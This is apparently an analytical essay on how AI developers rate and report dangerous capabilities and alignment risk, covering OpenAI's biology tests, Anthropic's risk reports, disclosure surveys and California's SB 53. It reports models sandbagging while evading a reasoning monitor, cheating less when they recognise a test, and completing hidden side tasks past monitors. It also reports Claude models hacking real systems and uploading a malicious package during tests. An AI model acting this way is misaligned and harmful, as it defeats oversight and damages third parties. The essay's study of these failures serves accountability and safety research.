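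The thresholds are less well established. OpenAI says each of the three new ones was "difficult" to set. It chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and also used a statistical baseline for the co-evolution test. It expects to change them, and the AAV threshold is preliminary too. Nobody really knows whether a model that scored 0.60 on the SHP2 test would be dangerous or one that scored 0.45 would be safe.

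The four tests also cover only part of the definition of Critical. If an expert can't create a new threat without solving a hard design problem, a model that is bad at design won't enable them to do it, so low scores are good evidence that the model hasn't reached Critical in this way. But a model could also reach Critical by producing a known, regulated threat from start to finish on its own, which requires no new design and isn't measured by any of the four tests. Astra may well be far from that ability, but these scores aren't evidence for that.

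### How the tests can mislead

Two of the three tests that Astra passed, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, may be *saturated*, meaning that scores have stopped rising as models improve. OpenAI first raised this possibility when the GPT-5.6 models scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on both, and it is now considering retiring the tests. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a threshold, but not how far a newer model exceeds it. Without these two tests, Astra would have one pass and one failure.

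Astra scores well above the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench, which covers unpublished procedures, but well below it on ProtocolQA, which covers well-known published ones. This is odd, because one would expect a language model to do better on published procedures. Differences in grading or in the experts who set the baselines could explain the gap, but it makes the four tests behind "three out of four" look less like measurements of the same skill.

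*Contamination* occurs when a model has seen a test's answers in training or can look them up during the test, which makes the model look better than it is. ChatGPT agent could browse the web, so OpenAI had to watch for answers it had looked up instead of worked out. OpenAI had reported that an older model, o3, scored 43% on ProtocolQA with browsing, just above the median expert, but the score fell below the median after further decontamination. For Astra's three new Critical tests, OpenAI used unpublished data to reduce contamination.

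One of the retired Critical tests had a leak of a different kind. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell it that only one was right, but the name of an environment variable, a setting the model could read, contained "single_true". Some interim versions of the model inferred from this how many right answers there were. The hint was substantial because picking one candidate at random would be right a fifth of the time, and the threshold was only 30%. The finished Astra scored 0%, so the leak evidently didn't inflate its result. OpenAI found the problem by reading transcripts, and no one could have found it from the scores alone.

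OpenAI scored the other retired test against another AI model's predictions, with no laboratory results to check them. The company worried that a strong model would increasingly get credit for copying that model's mistakes.

Other problems make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or more time might bring out abilities that its tests missed. This matters mainly for the decision not to rate Astra Critical, which depends on low scores reflecting real limits in the model's abilities.

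Sandbagging would have the same effect. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI doesn't report any sandbagging by Astra on the biology tests.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, again with a High rating in biology and chemistry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the High-level tests, but one outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Other outside results were mixed. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model recognized it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Saturated tests could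 also explain the lower scores, and the scores can't show which explanation is right.

### Do the results support the verdicts?

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety practices, argued that companies' reports on dangerous capabilities mostly don't support their claims. His main complaint was that companies published test results in which the model often looked capable, then announced that it was not dangerous without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

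His example from OpenAI was o3. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices but didn't say what would count as passing that point. Yet o3 did well on one nearly saturated biology test and, by his reading, matched or beat experts on the rest. The later correction to ProtocolQA slightly weakens that reading. He made similar complaints about Google and Anthropic. Google reported six multiple-choice biology tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison, and Anthropic mentioned thresholds for Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

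He also thought that companies' tests understated what their models could do. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already scored 0.51 with the older Sonnet 3.6. Google's score on its one AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. He wanted companies to explain how they interpret their results and what results would change their minds. He thought this should be easy, but that better elicitation and real accountability would take more resources.

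One reader objected, asking who decides what counts as a good evaluation. Another defended strict standards for calling a model dangerous, arguing that tests rarely require long memory or learning on the job, so a high score overstates how useful a model would be in practice. This is a serious point, and it could justify a company in not being alarmed by an expert-level score, but the company should then make the argument in its report. The same reader agreed that Anthropic's lack of transparency was a problem, and couldn't see why, on this view, Anthropic would treat one of its models as potentially dangerous and not the other. A third reader thought the cyber results were too low, and reported using Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown security flaws.

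Astra's card addresses much of the criticism. OpenAI gives a threshold for each biology test and explains its basis at least briefly, and for six of the eight tests it says how many experts the threshold draws on. It reports the High-level scores with and without refusals, and states how many tests Astra passed at each level. It also names uplift studies as a kind of evidence that could change its judgment about High. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) likewise ask developers to disclose how results inform decisions.

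The card still doesn't fully explain how the scores lead to the rating. OpenAI doesn't say why beating four-fifths of experts on a quiz amounts to meaningful help for a novice, or how many tests a model has to pass. It mentions prompting and scaffolding, but not in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether it elicited Astra's best performance. These gaps are tolerable for the High rating, because OpenAI is accepting the more cautious conclusion. Stein-Perlman was mainly objecting to claims that a model is *not* dangerous, and Astra's card contains two of those, one for Critical biology and one for AI self-improvement.

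The self-improvement claim is harder to check than the biology claim, which comes with thresholds and an admission that they are uncertain. On a test of finding real bugs in OpenAI's own research, Astra found 32 of 41, or 78.05%. OpenAI writes that this is below its indicative threshold for High but doesn't give the threshold in the text, so a reader can't tell from it how far short Astra fell.

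## How Anthropic reaches and revises a verdict on overall risk

Anthropic bases its conclusion that alignment risk is "low" or "very low" on an argument rather than a score, because no test measures how likely a model is to raise the chance of a later catastrophe. OpenAI, by contrast, can compare Astra's biology scores with thresholds.

Anthropic gives its full argument in *risk reports*, which cover all its models and come out every three to six months. In the system cards between them, it explains only what each new model changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly stronger model that Anthropic uses only in-house.

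Anthropic is concerned that a model with wide access inside a powerful organisation could use that access, unasked, to tamper with systems or decisions. It lists eight ways this could happen, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, or undermining decisions in a major government. The risk doesn't include honest mistakes or people's deliberate misuse of models. To show the scale of harm involved, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the example of raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more.

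In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks this is too narrow. He argues that most of the harm in the events leading up to the Hugging Face break-in was incidental. OpenAI's models corrupted part of the company's training process without setting out to, and the effect on safety research could have been as bad as deliberate sabotage.

### From eight claims to one word

In April, Anthropic asked two questions about Mythos Preview: would it attempt something harmful, and would the attempt succeed? The August argument has more parts. Anthropic sorts misalignment into three kinds and, for each, multiplies three quantities:

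*risk = chance that it exists × harm it would do × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop*

The overall risk is the sum of the risks from three kinds of misalignment. *Known* misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think its models have, such as working around a restriction to finish a task. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it would appear in a broad range of situations, so that training or testing should reveal it, and *context-dependent* if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

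| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known** | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| **Unknown and pervasive** | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| **Unknown and context-dependent** | No separate estimate | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

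The formula is true by definition, as thezvi points out, but nobody knows how to measure its quantities. Anthropic describes them in words such as "somewhat likely", which can't be multiplied.

Claim 1, which doesn't appear in the table, is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the oversight Anthropic relies on. Most of the argument depends on this claim. Much of Anthropic's evidence is that it has looked for dangerous behaviour and found none, which is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden such behaviour. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

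Anthropic uses four lines of evidence to assess Claim 3, on hidden pervasive misalignment. It considers the problem "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and also based on its alignment tests. Its experiments in training models to be misaligned and its review of how it trained the current models each lead it to a weaker rating of "somewhat unlikely". It then concludes that the problem is "very unlikely" overall. Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can support a stronger conclusion together if they are independent. But the experience with earlier models and the alignment tests both assume that a misaligned model would have shown signs of it, so a model that was good at hiding those signs would undermine both.

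Claim 5 is that a model trying to cause a catastrophe would usually need many attempts, and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably catch at least one. This reasoning works if the attempts are independent. If monitoring had a one-in-five chance of catching each attempt, it would have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. But if it missed the first for a reason that applied to all of them, ten attempts would be no easier to catch than one. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice, because Anthropic found out that Claude had been breaking into real systems during tests only through a retrospective review, which it began after the events at OpenAI.

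The last two claims cover what the formula leaves out. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are a good enough list of what could go wrong. Claim 8 is that the risk of somebody having deliberately made a model misaligned is "low". thezvi noticed that Claim 8 rules out a "very low" total, since a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported "very low". Either it made a mistake or it doesn't use the two phrases as points on a single scale.

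### What "low" and "very low" have meant since 2025

Neither phrase has a strict definition. thezvi calls the conclusion "kind of vibey" for this reason, and is inclined to say "medium" himself. A reader can't tell whether "very low" means one chance in a thousand or one in a million, and no later event could show that the rating was wrong. The wording is still useful for comparing Anthropic's views over time, if Anthropic uses it consistently.

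The phrase "very low" goes back at least to October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from that summer's models. Anthropic was still using the phrase in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

| Date | Document | Alignment risk |
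|---|---|---|
| **28 October 2025** | Pilot report | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| **February 2026** | Risk report | Very low |
| **7 April 2026** | Update on Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| **9 June 2026** | Card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Low" in the summary, "very low" in Section 2.4 |
| **25 June 2026** | The same card, corrected | Very low |
| **30 June 2026** | Card for Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models |
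| **24 July 2026** | Card for Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| **14 August 2026** | Risk report | Low |
| **1 September 2026** | Card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

Until August, Anthropic kept calling the overall risk "very low" even as it rose, so readers who saw only that label would have missed the increase. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but the model was also far more capable than earlier ones, and staff let it work with less supervision. While developing it, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged these errors tolerable at that level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for much stronger models.

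Anthropic compared Opus 5 with every model before Mythos Preview, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also reports that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 made a narrower comparison, with earlier Sonnet models only.

The June summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave the wrong risk rating for 16 days. Anthropic made a round of corrections on 11 June that standardised the spelling to American English but left the wrong rating in place. Anyone who saved that summary and compared it with the August report would find "low" in both and conclude that nothing had changed, when Anthropic had raised its rating for the first time.

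### Why the rating went up in August

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident with Mythos 5, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August.

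Anthropic then raised its rating to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents and adds that the company's arguments probably still supported a lower rating. As with OpenAI's precautionary ratings, Anthropic chose the higher rating without being convinced that it was correct.

If Anthropic becomes less sure of its argument, its estimate of the risk should rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is correct and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. Someone who is 95% confident in the argument should put the overall chance at about 6 in 10,000. Someone who is 80% confident in the same argument should put it at about 21 in 10,000, which is more than three times as high, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

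The incidents gave Anthropic good reason for doubt, more than it realised in August. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures. The outside company that built the tests had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, Claude's instructions said there was no connection, and Claude kept writing that its targets were simulated. On 9 September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

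In the worst case, Mythos 5, one of the two main models in the August report, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with its task.

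Claim 1 of the August argument still holds up fairly well after the incidents, since Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. Claim 2 looks weaker. Anthropic had already seen milder recklessness in its models, so this was known misalignment, but the company wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. The alignment tests also look weaker, because Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

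In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as bad or worse. This result is evidence against a much larger hidden problem, at least one that would leave traces of internet access.

In the September card, Anthropic judged that Claim 2 was as strong for Mythos 5.1 as before, because the new model's behaviour implied no more risk than Mythos 5's. The comparison is fair, but a model can be a big improvement on Mythos 5 and still be quite reckless. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time.

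The update to Claim 1 was less clear-cut. Mythos 5.1 performed 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview on LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic said its monitoring had also improved. Against the newer monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it, while Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time in both settings against an earlier monitor. Monitoring has therefore roughly kept pace with the models, though Mythos 5.1 succeeded more often than its predecessor in one setting, and Anthropic concluded that Claim 1 was not significantly weaker.

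### Evaluation awareness

Anthropic lists four ways in which its assessment could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they get bigger. They might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The first would make Claim 1 false and the last would make Claim 4 false, while models' ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence for both claims.

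Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a bigger problem for alignment tests than for capability tests. A model can pass a test of good behaviour by behaving well while it thinks someone is checking, but it can't fake the skill needed to pass a hacking test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic says its methods for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect. The company is trying to make its tests more realistic, but it can't be sure how often models recognise them as tests.

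In an Anthropic experiment that thezvi describes, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue a high score by almost any means. It then cheated often on impossible coding problems. When the researchers presented the same problems as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and often reasoned that the test was meant to check for restraint. The version without this training barely changed its behaviour. The experiment shows that a model with a serious flaw can look better when testers look for that flaw. It doesn't show that Anthropic's released models do the same, because Anthropic had set out to make this one cheat.

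Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. In the recreated PyPI scenario, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might be more careful on the real internet, but Mythos 5 had wrongly said that the real internet was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from these results, and it probably has to be without a test that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work.

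thezvi thinks that Anthropic underestimates the problem. It treats evaluation awareness as only partly undermining its alignment tests, whereas he expects the effect to be much larger in exactly the case that matters, when a model really is dangerously misaligned. He agrees that catastrophe in the near term is unlikely. But he had expected stronger arguments than he found, and finished the section slightly less confident that the risk was low.

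### The changed thresholds

The August report also describes changes to two thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since the previous report. One of them, CB-2, used to cover models that significantly helped people develop new weapons, and now covers only models that can replace scarce experts. thezvi accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries that the new threshold leaves out every other way a model could help.

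Results for Mythos 5.1 suggest that the change matters. Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help with weapons scenarios from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has given any Claude model a 4, which supports Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 under the new wording. Saving an expert meaningful time could easily have counted as significant help under the old wording.

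Another exercise was less clear-cut, even under the new wording. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from that of the generalists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This looks a lot like a model substituting for expertise, although five teams is a tiny sample and matching an ordinary specialist is not the same as matching one of the world's best.

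Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2, citing the model's lack of original ideas, its poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It also gave Mythos 5.1 the same extra restrictions on sensitive biology research as Mythos 5, so both models have more protection than a "below CB-2" classification would suggest.

The other change concerns automated AI research, where the threshold includes doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic reported in August that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive access to non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

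Both can be true, because Anthropic means the doubling as an early warning. It mainly fears AI progress that feeds on itself and multiplies effective scale at least a thousandfold within a year. Whether its models have reached the threshold still matters, because Anthropic plans to have several protections ready by then, including much stronger security and comprehensive logs of its AI development, and thezvi thinks it is not close to having them all.

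He has come to treat such thresholds as serious but not literal. He would expect a company to change a threshold if a model technically crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it was technically below the threshold. He thinks companies have made reasonable decisions so far, but he objects that a threshold that moves can't bind a company when it is in a hurry to release something, which is the point of setting one in advance.

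### Redactions, dates and missing evidence

Anthropic removes text from its public risk reports if publishing it would make misuse easier or would reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justifies. Its technical staff and some outside reviewers can read the full internal version, and Anthropic asks the reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), for example, is based on the internal version. The redactions matter most for automated research, because Anthropic withholds many of its leading indicators of how much AI is speeding up its work. The public therefore can't settle the disagreement between Anthropic and METR.

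The August report covers models as of 15 July, so it leaves out Opus 5, which Anthropic released nine days later. It does include later information about the models it covers, and the main reason for the new rating was a set of incidents that Anthropic disclosed after 15 July.

A complete risk report can still rest on a false assumption about safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic published its previous risk report in February, while the filters were still off, and did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. In the August chapter disclosing the failure, Anthropic revised its February rating from "very low" to "low". It found no clear malicious use, but admitted that other unknown problems were now more likely.

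Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to judge whether the August report was honest. According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the model's review concluded that the report was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that the report omitted the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. Mythos 5 is hardly an independent reviewer of its own developer, but it had access to internal records that almost nobody outside Anthropic had seen.

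## What system cards leave out, and what the law requires

Outsiders can judge a risk rating only by the evidence its developer publishes. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how much evidence developers publish. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish some of it, though much less than the researchers ask for.

### Three reports and one checklist

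McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, academia, advocacy groups and AI companies before drawing up STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. To grade a system card, a reader checks whether it explains, for each test, what danger the test relates to, how the company built and scored it, how the company tried to get the model's best performance, and how well the model and human experts did. The final items cover the company's conclusions. Each item earns full, partial or no credit. If a detail could help an attacker, the company can leave it out and still earn the credit, provided an outside body vouches for it.

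STREAM applies only to question sets, so it leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies. It also measures only how well a company describes a test, so a thorough description of a useless test would score well.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had also worked on STREAM. They chose reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, that were among the most detailed of the time, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was. For most tests, two of them graded separately and all three then settled any differences. They also gave each company a chance to object.

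No report did especially well. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. But the companies had different gaps. For example, all three used a version of SecureBio's virology test, but Google gave margins of error without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without margins of error. Between them, the reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, so each company could have improved its report a lot by copying the others.

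Google reported that its new Gemini model beat older Gemini models on six tests but gave no human scores, so readers could not tell whether the results were worrying. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published research and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model because the experts took a harder version of the test.

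OpenAI's choice of test version mattered too. On the version of the virology test it used, which has one right answer per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on its harder version, where they had to find every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Anyone who relied on o3's card would have missed this improvement. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it.

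None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. No company gave a sample question with an answer, a full account of its elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge without showing one, so a reader can't tell whether the test requires planning or just recall. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question with the sensitive parts blacked out. They also suggest letting an outside body check elicitation details that are commercially valuable or useful to attackers.

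The third omission matters most for ratings, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) partly corrects it. OpenAI wrote that a model had to do well on all three of the company's main hacking tests to be considered High, and that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. Yet on the consistency test the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%, a gap of about three attempts in 102, and OpenAI called the results comparable. Either the pass mark fell between those two scores or OpenAI also relied on something else.

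### Wider surveys of disclosure

Mamirov and colleagues' *AI Transparency Atlas* covers many more models in much less depth. They built an automated system that searched the web for public documentation on 50 models. Three language models then graded the coverage of each topic as detailed, superficial or absent, by majority vote. The whole process cost less than $3. Safety evaluations and critical risks made up 45% of the total score.

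Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, 148 out of 200 (4 points for each of the 50 models). They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

A score of 80% is weak evidence that a company's risk rating is sound, because none of the topics covers how a company gets from its results to a rating. Three language models that miss the same things would also agree on the wrong grade. The method works best for finding topics that companies barely mention.

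Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined whether documents support their claims. Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale and found 38.1% well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the rest in between. Safety claims did worse, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

The claims behind these figures came from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, an academic project that runs standard tests on language models. Mahule didn't sample frontier system cards as a group, so the figures don't show that only a quarter of the safety claims in those cards are well supported. Frontier developers have larger safety teams and publish far longer documents, so their figure could well be higher, though they also make claims that are harder to support.

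The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had disclosed about dangerous-capability tests on their leading models of late 2025.

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research | Scheming and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **OpenAI, GPT-5** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
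| **xAI, Grok 4** | Yes | Yes | No mention | Yes |
| **Meta, Llama 4** | Tests, but no details of scope or method | Yes | No mention | No mention |
| **Z.ai, GLM-4.6** | Only that it tested the released version | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| **DeepSeek, R1** | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| **Alibaba, Qwen3-Max** | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |

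The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is far bigger than any gap Reed and colleagues found among the leaders. The table also shows that a company can disclose tests without giving a rating. xAI named its biology and hacking benchmarks, but the institute found no corresponding classification under a safety framework. All eight companies have had time to release newer models, so some of the blanks may be out of date.

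In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula closely examined the 2026 card without giving it a numerical score. It compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because those results depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. OpenAI and Google had the same problem. Anthropic gave more information than either about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, but it had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data.

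Simula's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 disclosed several setbacks under a headline that was too reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the model about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, and at handling conversations about self-harm. Seven times a very low rate may still be low, so the multiple alone doesn't prove the headline wrong. But someone who reads only a card's summary can get the wrong idea, even when the card itself is complete. Simula found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

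The leading companies often don't fully explain how they elicited their models' capabilities, which makes low scores hard to interpret. Outsiders also can't rerun or even inspect many of the tests. Across the wider industry, the gaps are more basic. Five of the eight companies in the institute's table mentioned no tests of automated AI research, and four mentioned none for scheming, which fits the heavy losses on deception that Mamirov and colleagues found.

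### Late cards and silent changes

The Gemini 2.5 Pro report that Reed and colleagues graded came out on 27 June 2025, about three months after Google released the model in March. Google told Nolan and Kahn in April that it had tested the model before release, so it probably had at least some results by the time the model came out. It didn't answer their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had also tested the model.

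Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would put a car or a plane on the market and look into its safety later. The comparison fits a company that skips its safety tests better than one that is slow to publish them, but outsiders can't tell the two apart until the report appears.

A company can also publish on time and say very little. Critics faulted Meta's report on Llama 4 for being short and thin, and Meta's biology entry in the table is vague because the report gives so little detail.

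Both a model and its card can change after release. Mamirov and colleagues found that companies rarely update their documentation when they improve a model's capabilities, adjust its training or add safety measures. A change log only partly solves this. OpenAI's log for Astra and Anthropic's for Fable 5 record corrections to the documents, such as replaced scores or a corrected risk rating. Readers can't rely on such a log to learn whether the company has since retrained the model or loosened a filter. If nobody saved the earlier version, they also may not be able to tell from a short entry which sentences changed.

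Some cards have no change log. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, is dated 5 February 2026, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI has edited it since. The card's exact wording became important within days because of a new California law.

### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

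Each of these companies has to publish a safety framework and follow it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a *transparency report* on or before the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report has to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that includes all this meets the requirement. Under such a rule, Google could not have waited until June to report on a covered model it released in March.

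The word "summarise" gives companies a lot of discretion. SB 53 doesn't require test scores, human comparisons or an account of elicitation, so a company could probably comply with a few paragraphs and still fail nearly every item in STREAM. The law also has no procedure for correcting a report.

A company may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the removals as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A company that writes only a brief summary in the first place arguably doesn't have to justify the missing detail, because it hasn't removed anything.

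The law also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The term covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help doesn't count. Google's critical capability level for hacking is largely about that kind of help, so a model could reach an important threshold set by its developer without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

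Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The public can't obtain these summaries or reports through a records request, although the office will publish anonymised annual figures on incidents from 2027.

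An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the in-house assessments public, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Dropping that requirement was a significant concession, because companies often use their strongest models internally first. SB 53 does not itself require a public report on a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company was using only in-house in August 2026. But a company that promises such reports in its framework must publish them.

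Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut that maximum from $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. One million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law classifies as large, so a public finding that the company had broken the law would probably hurt it more than the fine.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

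*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the first prominent accusation under SB 53. Days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released it without safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI's framework links those safeguards to a High cybersecurity classification, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in that category.

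OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In a note near the end of the card, it had already written that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording could be read as requiring these safeguards before in-house use of any model at the High level for hacking. OpenAI said it had meant only models that could also work on their own for long periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

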